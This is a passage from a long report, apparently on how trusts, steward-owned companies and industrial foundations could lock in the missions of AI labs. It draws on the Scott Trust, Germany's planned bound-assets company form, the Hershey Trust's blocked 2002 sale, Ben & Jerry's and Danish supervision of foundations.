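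The objects clause did little to constrain this decision. Sunde's argument drew on the subsidiary object, but the trust could have used the same object to justify keeping the paper. The trust also wrote the criteria and judged whether the deal met them. If anything, the clause pushed the trust toward a sale, because a trust that saw the *Observer* as a burden on the *Guardian* had a duty to put the *Guardian* first.

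Under the opening words of the clause, the board must have regard to how it has pursued its object in the past. The journalists might have cited this wording, but it helps the trust more than it helps them, because the trust has a record of giving up other assets to protect the *Guardian*. The group sold the *Manchester Evening News* in 2010 and its half of Auto Trader, a car-sales business, in 2014, though both had helped to pay for the *Guardian* for years.

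A proposal to sell the *Guardian* would have been a real test of the clause, because no reading of it permits that sale. In *A stabilising force in a fractured world* (January 2026), the chair of the Scott Trust still gave the *Guardian*'s independence as the reason the trust exists. The staff were in effect complaining that the trust's purpose was too narrow, and they had no legal means of widening it. A right to challenge amendments, like the one at Zeiss, would not have helped them, because the trust did not need to amend anything.

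### A lock written into law

The owners of an ordinary German company cannot bind their successors permanently. The Deutscher Anwaltverein explains that the shareholders' meeting always keeps the power to change the articles. The articles can require a large majority or even unanimity, but a clause that rules out change altogether is void. Founders who want stronger protection against change therefore give a foundation a golden share.

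Campaigners for steward-ownership have spent years asking for a form of company with the lock set by law. According to the Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a free-market think tank that opposes the idea, the previous government made it the 37th of 41 points in a growth plan in 2024, shortly before collapsing. The finance minister at the time, Christian Lindner, had dismissed the proposal as a superfluous concern of the Berlin bubble, but the next government included it in its 2025 coalition agreement. In February 2026 the justice and finance ministries outlined a "company with bound assets" in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (Bundesjustizministerium, 2026).

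Such a company would have members instead of ordinary shareholders. They could not sell or bequeath their membership. Each would normally have one vote, though a founder could have more votes or a veto. The company would have to keep all its profits. A member who left would get back no more than they had put in. If the company closed, anything left after paying creditors and departing members would go to another company of the same type or to the state.

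The ministries also want to block the obvious ways around the lock. Managers could not receive bonuses tied to profits, and investors could not lend money in return for a share of the profits. The company could not convert into another German legal form, and could move abroad only by adopting a form with a comparable lock. The audit associations that already inspect Germany's cooperatives would check that the company complied.

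The lock would restrict the use of the company's money but not its purpose. The leaders of an AI lab in this form could never get rich by selling it, but they could move it from safety research into advertising without breaking the lock. The ministries are considering whether to let founders add their own clauses that can't be changed later, for instance on the type of business or on selling parts of it. Without such a clause, the form would not restrain leaders who care more about power or winning a race than about money.

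As of early November 2026, the new company form was still only a plan. In July, Green members of parliament had asked the government to produce a bill as soon as possible in their motion *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026). In October, the government introduced a bill to modernise cooperative law, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will genossenschaftliche Rechtsform stärken* (2026). The coalition had promised that reform in the same sentence as the new company form. On 3 November, there was still no bill for the new form, and a business adviser's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), was criticising the ministries' outline.

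Business and professional bodies mostly doubt that Germany needs a separate legal form for companies with locked assets. Only two of the country's 79 chambers of industry and commerce, along with some companies, told their national association that they saw a need for one (DIHK, 2026). The tax advisers' chamber, the Bundessteuerberaterkammer, argued in its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) that existing law can already achieve the same aims.

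Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 417 family companies in which 72% favoured a legal form of this kind and 42% could imagine using it themselves. But owners give up nothing by favouring an extra option, and the survey predates the ministries' outline by five years.

The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, objects most to the permanence of the lock, which it calls rule by the "dead hand". It argues that no founder can write rules that will suit a company for ever, least of all when AI is upending established businesses. It also expects a locked company to struggle in a crisis, because the company could not bring in investors who want a return and its lenders could not exchange their loans for shares. If the company became insolvent, creditors would have to seize its buildings and machines one by one, which makes a break-up more likely than a sale of the whole business.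 The association would prefer a foundation with a veto, because a court can review whether the foundation has abused it.

Supporters of the form share some of the concerns about money. Beck and colleagues want to keep the lock but allow profit-linked loans and performance pay. They argue that the real safeguard is keeping investors' returns separate from votes. They also oppose the periodic tax that the ministries want in place of inheritance tax.

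The objection about finance is strong for AI labs. A lab that needs billions of dollars in outside funding could not use the form as the ministries have outlined it, and the Greens' version would bring back the investors whose influence the lock is meant to limit. The objection to permanence is weaker, because a mission-driven founder wants to stop future leaders from changing their minds, even if that harms the business somewhat.

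A lock set by statute would be harder for a company's leaders to remove than one in a private charter, because the members could not vote to lift it. Parliament could still remove it for every company at once. The US tax law of 1969 similarly changed the rules for American industrial foundations, regardless of what their founders had written.

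## Boards that appoint their own successors

In most industrial foundations, the board that applies the founder's charter appoints its own members. When one dies, retires or reaches the end of a term, the others vote on a replacement.

Self-appointment prevents anyone from buying control. An investor could own every share on the market and still have no say over who sits on the foundation's board, and managers cannot remove guardians who criticise them. Self-appointment also lets a majority perpetuate itself. Suppose six of ten guardians agree with one another and four dissent. When one of the six leaves, the remaining five can outvote the four and choose someone who thinks as they do. They can fill dissenters' seats in the same way, until the majority holds all ten. This helps a founder whose first guardians believe in the purpose, but it equally keeps a majority in control after it has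 lost interest in that purpose.

Hardly anyone can hold such a board to account. A charitable trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for wasting its money, and the people it helps generally have no right to sue either. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call self-appointed guardians with power over investors "agents without principals". In the United States, the main check on a charity's trustees is the state attorney general, usually an elected politician, who can take them to court. Pennsylvania's attorneys general have intervened several times at the Hershey Trust.

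### Milton Hershey's gift

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded a boarding school for orphan boys near his chocolate factory in Pennsylvania in 1909. In 1918, three years after her death, he gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including shares in the chocolate company worth $60 million. He did not announce the gift, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* five years later. The school now also admits girls and children who are not orphans.

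According to Kurie's November 2025 essay *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, the Hershey trust holds about 28% of the chocolate company's equity and 80% of its votes. The trustee is itself a company, the Hershey Trust Company. Members of its board serve as the school's managers and direct how the trust invests and spends. This small group, usually called the trustees, therefore runs the school and its endowment and controls the chocolate company through the trust's votes.

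The deed of trust gives the trustees "full power and authority" over the trust's investments and does not require them to keep control of the company. Each generation of trustees has chosen to keep it, though in 2002 they tried to sell. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) reconstruct the attempt day by day in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*.

### The attempted sale of 2002

Hershey shares made up 57% of the trust's assets in 2002. The technology bubble had burst, Enron and WorldCom had collapsed, and the trustees worried about what would happen to the school if the chocolate company got into trouble too. Their case for selling came from standard investment theory. Suppose ten companies have the same expected return and the same variance, a measure of how widely returns swing, and their returns are independent. Money spread equally across all ten has the same expected return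 as money in one, but a tenth of the variance. An investor who holds a single company therefore takes extra risk without a higher expected return. The trust's investment adviser testified that its portfolio was twice as risky as a typical university's.

In December 2001, the attorney general's office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. They considered having the company buy back some of their shares, but decided instead to invite bids for the whole company.

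The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the planned sale of Hershey on 25 July 2002. Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, told employees about the plan with tears in his eyes and said publicly that he disagreed with it. Local people started a campaign called "Derail the Sale", with a message crafted by a former Hershey marketing executive. They held a rally and put up yard signs, one of which called the Hershey Trust "an oxymoron". The school's alumni association asked the attorney general to remove the trust's leaders, and six former trustees spoke out against the sale. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was the Republican candidate for governor that November, also opposed it, as did his Democratic opponent.

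On 12 August, Fisher petitioned the local Orphans' Court, which has jurisdiction over the trust, to require court approval for any sale. Eleven days later he asked the court to stop the trustees from selling in the meantime. At the hearing on 3 September, a former Hershey chief executive predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the main one in Hershey.

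Fisher's office conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified, but argued that it had no need to sell within days or weeks. It also argued that the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust is the public, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that a charity benefits the public by achieving its purpose, which in this case was the school. In their view, jobs that happened to depend on the trust's investments were not part of that purpose.

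The day after the hearing, the judge issued a preliminary injunction temporarily blocking the sale. In his written opinion, he cited the likely harm to employees and the township and noted that the trust had always earned more than the school spent. Legal experts told newspapers they expected the trustees to win on appeal.

By then the bidders were close to submitting offers. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 a share, compared with a market price of $62.50 before the news. It promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. The 17 trustees met for ten hours on 17 September. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Just before midnight they announced that they had voted ten to seven to reject all the bids. The next day the appeals court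 upheld the injunction by four votes to one.

In October the court lifted the injunction but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell. In November, Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new members, all from central Pennsylvania, would replace them. Fisher had run television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, but he lost the election by almost ten percentage points.

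Pennsylvania also changed its law that November. Trustees of a charitable trust must now consider how important an investment is to the local economy. Before selling a controlling stake in a listed company that the founder gave to the trust, they must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general challenges the sale, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is necessary, for example to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust. Hershey's trustees are still free to keep control of the company. Milton Hershey's deed did not bar them from selling it, but this law, passed 84 years after his gift, comes close to doing so.

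### What blocking the sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff, both law professors, used the episode to measure how much the trust's control was costing. They carried out an event study, which estimates how far a piece of news moved a share price after allowing for movements in the whole market. Using the 100 trading days before the news broke, they estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved with the S&P 500 index of large US companies:

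expected return = λ + φ × market return

Here λ is a constant and φ measures how strongly Hershey's stock responds to the market. They subtracted the expected return from the actual return on a given day and attributed the difference, called the "abnormal" return, to the news.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return | Abnormal return in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
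| 25 July | Trustees plan to sell | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% | 21.3 |
| 4 September | Court blocks the sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% | −3.9 |
| 18 September | Trustees have withdrawn | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% | −9.8 |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancy in the last row.)

Some competitors' share prices also rose on 25 July, and adjusting for this reduced Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%. Because a study of one company might mistake an ordinary swing for an effect, Klick and Sitkoff also calculated abnormal returns for 600 randomly chosen days in the surrounding years. The movements on 25 July and 18 September were still far outside the normal range, but the fall on the day of the injunction no longer met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

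Klick and Sitkoff interpreted the July jump as an agency cost, the loss that arises when people manage money that is not their own. The trustees had more than three-quarters of the votes, so they could have made the company's managers pursue a more profitable strategy. If the company was worth 25.5% more without them, the trustees had failed to do so. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders a total of $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust, or 15% of its assets.

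Those dollar figures are too high even if the percentage is right. Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% to the company's closing market value on 25 July, $10.7 billion, which already included the jump. The company was worth about $8.5 billion the day before, so the gain was closer to $2.2 billion, and the trust's share about $700 million.

Klick and Sitkoff's suggestion that all of this was a loss to society is also doubtful. Investors may have expected a buyer to overpay, in which case Hershey's shareholders would have gained at the expense of the buyer's shareholders. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trustees should have taken the money anyway. That is a good answer from the school's point of view, but an overpayment would not have made society richer.

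The trustees may have been cautious rather than lazy. Klick and Sitkoff give the example of a company that must choose between a project with a guaranteed return of $100 and one with a 60% chance of $200, which is worth $120 on average. Shareholders with many investments would prefer the second. A trust that depends on one company might prefer the first. Hershey's managers had long been cautious for the school's sake. When demand for chocolate boomed after the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor rationed the company's products and built silos to store cocoa beans instead of expanding its factories.

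Klick and Sitkoff count such caution as an agency cost too. They are right about a trust whose purpose is to fund a school, because it could have sold the shares and bought safer investments. The same reasoning would not apply to an AI lab whose guardians were supposed to give up profit for safety. Its shares might well jump on news that the guardians were leaving, but that could mean the guardians had been giving up profit as intended.

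### The town's stake

The sale's opponents thought the trust had obligations to the town as well as the school. Kurie, an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey, writes that employees, residents, local businesses and former pupils had come to rely on the trust's control of the company. For decades the trust had supported the wider community, and the company's unionised workforce had stayed local while many other American manufacturers closed plants. He thinks a sale to Wrigley would almost certainly have led to relocation or downsizing.

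Some residents also saw the company as part of their identity. Florida Trend's *Business Beat* quotes August Memmi, a member of the local township's governing board: "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity."

The deed gives this view little support. It requires the trust's income to be "exclusively devoted" to the school. Opponents of the sale pointed out that the deed also gives local orphans priority for admission, but that priority only determines which children the school takes first. Klick and Sitkoff add that keeping the company was an inefficient way to help the town, because the trust could have sold its shares, given the town the whole gain and still had a safer portfolio.

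Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* is more sympathetic to those who voted against the sale and accepts that a trustee could reasonably have decided either way. But it condemns the attorney general's argument that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, saying the argument reversed basic principles of trust law.

The critics of the intervention have the better legal case. But the sale could have hurt the town, and nobody had offered to compensate it. It is less clear whether blocking the sale protected jobs. In 2007 the company, still under the trust's control, announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, cut 1,500 jobs and open a factory in Mexico. Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open, but Mars bought Wrigley in 2008, so the promise would soon have depended on a different owner.

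### Fees, overstayed terms and new bids

The Hershey trust's wealth put little pressure on its trustees to expand its school. In 2005 the trust had $8.8 billion, yet the school served no more children than in 1963. In 1999 the trustees had asked a court for permission to spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute. The judge refused, finding that the Hersheys had wanted to care for as many children as the income allowed. The school's alumni association tried to sue the trustees for breach of trust, but in 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that it had no right to do so.

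The trustees did act against the company's management in 2007. They complained that the company's shares had risen only half as fast as the S&P 500 since January 2002, and replaced most of its board. They also pledged to keep control, which ended informal merger talks with Cadbury.

In 2011 Robert Reese, a member of the Hershey Trust's board, accused the board of financial irregularities. He withdrew the charges when he was not kept on the board, but the attorney general's office continued to investigate, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016) reports that the inquiry concerned allegedly excessive board pay and the purchase of a golf course with school money. The inquiry ended in a 2013 agreement that limited the trustees' pay and the number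 of related posts they could hold, but imposed no penalties.

Three years later the office was investigating again, this time over excessive spending and how long trustees had served. Fortune (2016) reported that it was asking three of them to step down because they had exceeded the customary ten-year limit. Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* notes that two earlier investigations had cleared the trustees, so the more serious allegations remained unproven.

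The two sides settled in July 2016. The main terms, from the official announcement in FOX43's *Office of Attorney General Reaches Agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016), were:

- Trustees may serve for ten years, or eleven in exceptional circumstances. Three had to leave by the end of 2016 and two more by the end of 2017.
- The board must give the attorney general's office 30 days' notice before electing a new member, and disclose any relationship between the candidate and existing members.
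- Basic pay is $110,000 a year, or no more than $80,000 for trustees who are also directors of the chocolate company or its sister company, which runs hotels and an amusement park.
- No more than three trustees may sit on the chocolate company's board at the same time.

The agreement did not affect the trust's right to vote its shares. It came from the office of the attorney general, Kathleen Kane, who had lost her licence to practise law while under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. A court later convicted her, and she resigned.

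During the investigation, Mondelez, the owner of Cadbury, offered $23 billion for Hershey. Hershey rejected the offer, and FoodIngredientsFirst's *Fourth Hershey Trust Board Member Quits in 12 Months* explains that no deal could succeed without the trust, which then had 81% of the votes. Mondelez gave up that August. It tried again in December 2024, and the trust reportedly rejected that offer as too low. This suggests that the trustees might sell at a high enough price, although they would also have to satisfy the 2002 law.

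The trust's share of the company's equity has fallen from about 31% in 2005 to 28%, which has let it diversify a little, but it still has control, with about 80% of the votes. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter still described the trustees as self-perpetuating. They also noted that the trustees' duty to raise money for the school mostly matches what other shareholders want, which is much less true of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

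### Guardians who do too much

Critics of the Hershey trustees mostly accuse them of neglect. Fried and Reiter worry more about self-appointed guardians who pursue a mission recklessly, and their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to give it a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. They could overrule Unilever to protect the social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

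For about two decades, Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. In 2022 Unilever permanently gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors' decision hurt investors and secured the sales the directors had wanted to stop.

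Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who answer to nobody can be "worse than useless". Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. The facts also allow a different interpretation. The directors could announce a boycott but could not carry it out, because Unilever controlled the business. With more power, they might have achieved their aim, though perhaps at an even higher cost to investors.

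### Other ways to choose guardians

Term limits are the simplest remedy for a board that has become closed to outsiders, but a majority can still pass control to people who agree with it. At Hershey, the customary ten-year limit had no effect until the attorney general insisted on it. Enforcing it then brought a large turnover. Fortune (2016) reported that the departures, together with a planned expansion from 10 members to 13, left nine seats to fill. But the trust itself hired the recruitment firm that would find candidates, and the published terms did not stop departing trustees from voting on their replacements.

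An outside nominator deals with this more directly. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board from among its own members, so the board cannot simply choose its own successors. But the Academy's members also elect one another, so a self-appointing body still makes the choice, one step further from the company. The arrangement works if the outside body cares about the foundation's purpose and has no stake in the company's profits. An AI lab could ask a scientific academy to play this role, but would have to make sure the academy did not come to depend on the lab for grants. Hershey's version is weaker, since the attorney general learns candidates' names in advance but has no right to veto them under the published terms.

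Employees can also elect some of the guardians, as they do at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where their representatives are a minority of the board. Such representatives can question the other guardians and may know more about what is happening inside the company, but they cannot win a vote alone. Employees also have their own interests, and at Hershey they would probably have voted for whoever promised to keep the factories open. Many employees at AI labs own shares, and Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* arguing that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about the social mission.

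Anthropic's investors have a more drastic remedy. A large enough majority of them can dismiss the guardians of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Fried and Reiter. This protects investors from a repeat of Ben & Jerry's, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes the guardians less able to pursue the mission when investors object.

Klick and Sitkoff cautiously favour giving more people the right to enforce a charitable trust, because attorneys general have political reasons either to ignore trustees or to interfere for the wrong purpose. By 2008 almost half of US states allowed a trust's donor to sue to enforce it. That right would not have helped at Hershey in 2002, because Milton Hershey had died in 1945. Most founders of today's AI labs are still alive, but several run the companies that the guardians are supposed to restrain.

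## State supervision of foundations and trusts

Since an industrial foundation has no shareholders, someone else has to enforce its purpose. At Hershey, this was the job of an elected attorney general, whose office took an interest in the trust every few years. In Denmark, the permanent supervisor is the Danish Business Authority, a government agency that also runs the business register.

### The Danish Business Authority

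The authority's powers come from the Enterprise Foundation Act, which Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen (2024) summarise in *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*. A foundation becomes a legal person only when the authority registers it, after checking that its charter is lawful and states a specific purpose. After registration, the guardians need the authority's approval to amend the charter or to make any decision that could threaten the foundation's existence or its compliance with the charter.

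The act does not define when guardians may change the purpose. The prevailing view among legal scholars is that they may do so only if the old purpose has become impossible to achieve or there are compelling reasons to abandon it. Other scholars would accept good reasons. Under either test the guardians have to convince an outsider, whereas the members of the Scott Trust's company need only agree among themselves.

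Each year the foundation must produce an audited report that discloses management pay, dealings with related parties and its grant policy. The authority publishes these reports and checks a random sample. It can also demand any other information and appoint an outside auditor or lawyer to investigate, according to Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018).

The authority can dismiss guardians who break the rules and recover excessive pay. Guardians who make grants outside the charter's purposes also risk a fine, although the authorities prefer dismissal to criminal charges. Thomsen reports that the authority seldom replaces a board but occasionally intervenes over grants or guardians' pay. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template for national legislation, also describes the Danish powers as extensive but sparingly used.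 Dismissals may be rare because the threat of dismissal keeps guardians honest or because the authority is reluctant to confront them.

The authority may check only whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter. It cannot overrule a business decision that it thinks unwise.

A founder and anyone with a special right under the charter can also sue a Danish foundation, but its grant recipients usually cannot. Eldar and Ørberg add that donors who suspect misuse would normally report it to the authority because suing is expensive.

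### Foundations that kept their profits

Denmark tightened its rules after finding that many foundations were giving little away. A government survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations distributed nothing in 1982, and that foundations put 78% of that year's income into building up their own finances. When nearly two-thirds pay nothing in the same year, the charitable purposes in their charters are not having much effect. A single foundation's year without grants proves little, since it may be saving for a large project or helping its company through a difficult period.

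Denmark's parliament passed a foundation law in 1984. Under the present act, guardians must spend the foundation's income on its purposes, but they may keep a reasonable amount in reserve. The act sets no percentage, so someone must judge what is reasonable. American private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year, which an official can check by calculation.

Eldar and Ørberg describe two cases in which Danish regulators made that judgment. In one, a foundation and its companies had earned large returns for years without distributing anything to the beneficiaries. The foundation argued that fierce competition forced it to strengthen its businesses. The regulators looked at the size of its surpluses, decided it was neglecting its purpose, and told it to start making distributions.

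In the other case, a foundation owned all the shares in a company but had distributed only 6% of the company's surplus, half of it to the purposes in the foundation's charter. The foundation pointed to the company's investments and to donations the company had made directly. The regulators replied that the foundation had to use its power as a shareholder to obtain enough money for its own purposes.

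In a third case, a foundation spent all its income maintaining a holiday home used mainly by its own board members. After the authority intervened, the board had to sell the house.

The regulators could decide these cases without expertise in the companies' products. The accounts showed how much money came in and where it went, and the charter stated where it should have gone.

### Independence and the duty to explain

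Danish law also limits who may sit on the board. The founder and the founder's family may not hold a majority of the seats without the authority's consent, and at least a third of the board members must be independent of them.

Beyond that minimum, Denmark relies on "comply or explain". A Committee on Foundation Governance publishes recommendations, including some on board independence, and each foundation must report on how it follows them. Lauritzen Fonden's *Statutory report on foundation governance* (2024) uses the standard form for this. The law firm Moalem Weitemeyer's *New Recommendations On Foundation Governance (Commercial Foundations)* (2025) announced a revised set of recommendations.

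A foundation may depart from a recommendation if it explains why and what it does instead. *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a guide by the law firm HjulmandKaptain, points out that a departure breaks no rule and carries no immediate penalty. But if the explanation is poor, the authority may ask questions and perhaps order the board to comply.

This flexibility suits a small foundation that cannot find enough qualified outsiders. It would be less useful against AI lab leaders who had filled the foundation's board with allies, since they could probably write a plausible explanation. The European Law Institute would set a firmer legal minimum, requiring at least two guardians, or one on a board of three, to be independent of the founders, their family, the foundation's managers, and the managers and directors of the companies it owns. Two independent guardians on a board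 of nine could still lose every vote.

### Supervisors outside Denmark

Other countries give the job to different people, with very different powers.

| Supervisor | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German state authorities | Information they demand from the foundation | Dismiss guardians | Many supervise private foundations only lightly |
| Charity Commission for England and Wales | Documents and records, through a formal inquiry | Dismiss trustees and order specific action | Covers only charities |
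| US state attorneys general | What trustees report or an investigation uncovers | Go to court or negotiate a settlement | Limited resources and infrequent action |
| Enforcer of a US purpose trust | Depends largely on the trust document | Ask a court to hold trustees to the purpose | The founder may choose the enforcer |

German law also lets a founder be the only member of a foundation's board, so a lightly supervised private foundation may have no effective check on its founder.

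In the United States, a state attorney general answers to the voters of that state. Eldar and Ørberg cite research arguing that this weakens the incentive to police large nonprofits whose work extends beyond the state's borders. An AI lab is an extreme case, because most of the people its products could help or harm live elsewhere. An attorney general may still act when a case is prominent enough, as California's did when negotiating an agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring.

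The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can withdraw a nonprofit's federal tax exemption, but it cannot dismiss the board, and it often lacks the practical capacity to judge whether a subsidiary is serving the nonprofit's mission. Withdrawing the exemption would also take money from the charity while leaving the company's leaders in place.

A purpose trust may have even less public supervision. Under Delaware law (12 Del. C. § 3556), a non-charitable purpose trust needs no identifiable beneficiary. If it has none, nobody can sue as a beneficiary, and an attorney general's authority over charities may not extend to it. The founder can name an enforcer in the trust document, who can sue the trustees if they ignore the purpose.

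The enforcer may be the only outside check, so the terms of the appointment matter. An enforcer needs money for lawyers and access to the trust's records. The trust document also has to provide for a successor whom the trustees do not choose. If the founders of an AI lab run the company, pick the first trustees and name a friend as enforcer, the trustees and the enforcer all owe their positions to the founders, whom they might have to oppose.

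A purpose trust can also fail to protect the charity that receives the profits. Eldar and Ørberg note that a founder could copy Patagonia's structure, keep control through the trust and sell shares to outside investors, and that no rule would ensure the charity received any income.

### How quickly a supervisor can act

A supervisor's speed matters less when guardians need its permission in advance. If a Danish board wants to amend its charter, the old charter remains in force until the supervisor approves the change.

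When a foundation can act without permission, delay helps whoever has broken the rules. The European Law Institute's model law would give a foundation six months after the end of its financial year to submit audited accounts. If the year ended in December, an improper payment made in early January might not appear in submitted accounts for almost 18 months. The authority would then have to give the board a chance to correct the problem before using warnings, penalties or a lawsuit. It could dismiss guardians only for severe misconduct, after other measures had failed, and they could appeal to a court. The model law requires the authority to decide in a "timely fashion" but sets no deadline.

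A court can act much faster when asked to stop a single, clearly defined transaction. In the Hershey case, the judge blocked the sale 12 days after the attorney general requested an emergency order. A judge could also halt the sale of an AI lab. But a lab can abandon its mission through hundreds of ordinary decisions about hiring, computing power and release dates, none of which would give a court an obvious transaction to block.

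### Why a mission is harder to supervise than money

Self-dealing, in which insiders use a foundation to benefit themselves, is almost as easy to judge as payouts. If a guardian sold a building to the foundation, an auditor can check who the buyer and seller were and what similar buildings cost.

Suppose an AI lab tests a new model for three weeks and releases it, and a former employee complains that responsible development required three months. To decide who is right, the supervisor would need to know what further tests might have found and what competitors would have done during the delay. It would also have to consider whether income from an early release would pay for more safety research. Experts could reasonably disagree about these questions, and any harm might appear only years later.

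The law is also an obstacle, because European supervisors generally cannot replace a board's business judgment with their own, and a release date looks like a business decision. The European Law Institute would allow an exception if a foundation's board had acted on clearly insufficient information or for improper reasons. This exception could be useful at an AI lab, where a supervisor might be unable to say whether a model was safe enough to release but could establish whether the guardians had seen the test results before agreeing to the release.

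Rules on payouts can work against a social mission. A lab may need to reinvest its profits in safety research, while a European supervisor wants them paid out to charity. A 2016 British law on "social investments" addresses this conflict by letting a charity leave profits in a company that directly serves its purposes. The trustees must review such investments from time to time and be able to justify them.

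Eldar and Ørberg regard the Charity Commission as a good model for supervising missions, but the cases they cite are about how charities spent their money. At the Cowesby Trust, the commission found that none of the charity's spending had advanced its stated purpose, and a former trustee was disqualified for ten years. Another charity, Fashion for Relief, had spent heavily on luxury travel and hotels and little on charitable work. These cases show that the commission can catch wasteful or self-interested trustees, but they provide little evidence that it could tell whether a technology company was developing its products responsibly.

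Under American tax law, a nonprofit can avoid tax on business income if the business is substantially related to its charitable purpose. Eldar and Ørberg explain that tax planners interpret this test so broadly that OpenAI's nonprofit could treat sales of ChatGPT as related to its mission. If selling a popular product counts as serving the mission, the test will rarely show that a company has drifted from its mission.

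### Certification and stronger oversight

Eldar and Ørberg propose different remedies for different missions. If a company exists to help a particular group, such as people who struggle to find work or borrow money, an outside body could certify that it does business with them. The certifier would set criteria, audit the company's records and repeat the review periodically. The United States already uses this kind of certification for lenders that serve poor communities.

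Eldar and Ørberg doubt that anyone can certify public goods such as responsible AI, so for these they would require the nonprofit to file an explanation of how its subsidiary pursues the mission. A public authority would review the filing and investigate if necessary. It could, for example, dismiss the nonprofit's board for consistently refusing to use its votes to support the mission, and a court could review the dismissal.

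Eldar and Ørberg concede that regulators cannot write clear criteria for good social performance, and they expect monitoring to help most when a company has largely abandoned its mission. They also doubt that current American authorities could administer even flexible payout rules. Still, they argue that officials already make similar judgments, such as whether a nonprofit's business income is related to its purpose. But by their account planners stretch this test, so it is a poor precedent for strict supervision.

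The European Law Institute is warier of powerful supervisors. It warns that they could expose foundations to political capture and expropriation, and that slow officials could harm businesses that need to react quickly. Its funders included the Novo Nordisk Foundation and several other enterprise foundations, which have an interest in light regulation. The warning still deserves attention in the case of AI, because a government that could dismiss a lab's guardians for neglecting a vaguely worded mission might use that power to obtain the lab's technology.

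Another of Eldar and Ørberg's proposals would require much less judgment. A nonprofit would have to disclose who else owns shares in its company, and nobody with a financial interest in the company could sit on the nonprofit's board. They say no country currently has such a rule. A supervisor could check compliance from share registers and contracts, without deciding what responsible AI means. The rule would also keep founders who own shares in their lab off the board. But it would not reduce the lab's need for money, and Eldar and Ørberg acknowledge that an investor can put heavy pressure on a formally independent board.

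## How founders and families keep control through a foundation

A founder who gives a company to a foundation gives up its value but can keep control. The founder can keep the voting shares and donate the rest, or donate all the shares and run the foundation that receives them. Either way, the family usually pays less tax, and no outsider can buy the company.

### What the gift buys

Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $1 billion, and her heirs will owe estate tax at 40%, the current US rate on large estates. If she dies owning all the shares, her heirs owe $400 million and may have to sell much of the company to pay it. Suppose instead that, before she dies, she divides the shares so that 5% of the capital carries all the votes, and gives the other 95% to a charitable foundation. Her heirs then inherit shares worth about $50 million, owe $20 million in tax and control the whole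 company.

The heirs have $30 million after tax instead of the $600 million they would otherwise have had, but the gift gives them control of the company. That is why it appeals most to families who care more about running the company than about what it is worth.

Tax is only one reason founders use foundations. In Germany, they also do so when they have no suitable heir, when their children are quarrelling, or when they want to keep shaping the company after they die, according to *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Block, Jarchow and colleagues, 2020).

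How secure the founder is depends on what she gives away and on who runs the foundation:

| Stage | What the founder keeps | Who could remove her as chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| She owns every share | All the votes and profits | Nobody |
| She gives the non-voting shares to a foundation | All the votes | Nobody, even if the foundation's board is fully independent |
| She gives it the voting shares too, and chairs its board | One vote on the board, and the loyalty of members she chose | A majority of the foundation's board |
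| The charter also lets her appoint and dismiss the other guardians | Control of the board | In practice only a court or supervisor, if she breaks the law or the charter |
| She dies and relatives inherit her votes or seats | Nothing, but the family keeps her position | Whoever could have removed her can remove them |

### The Ford family's voting shares

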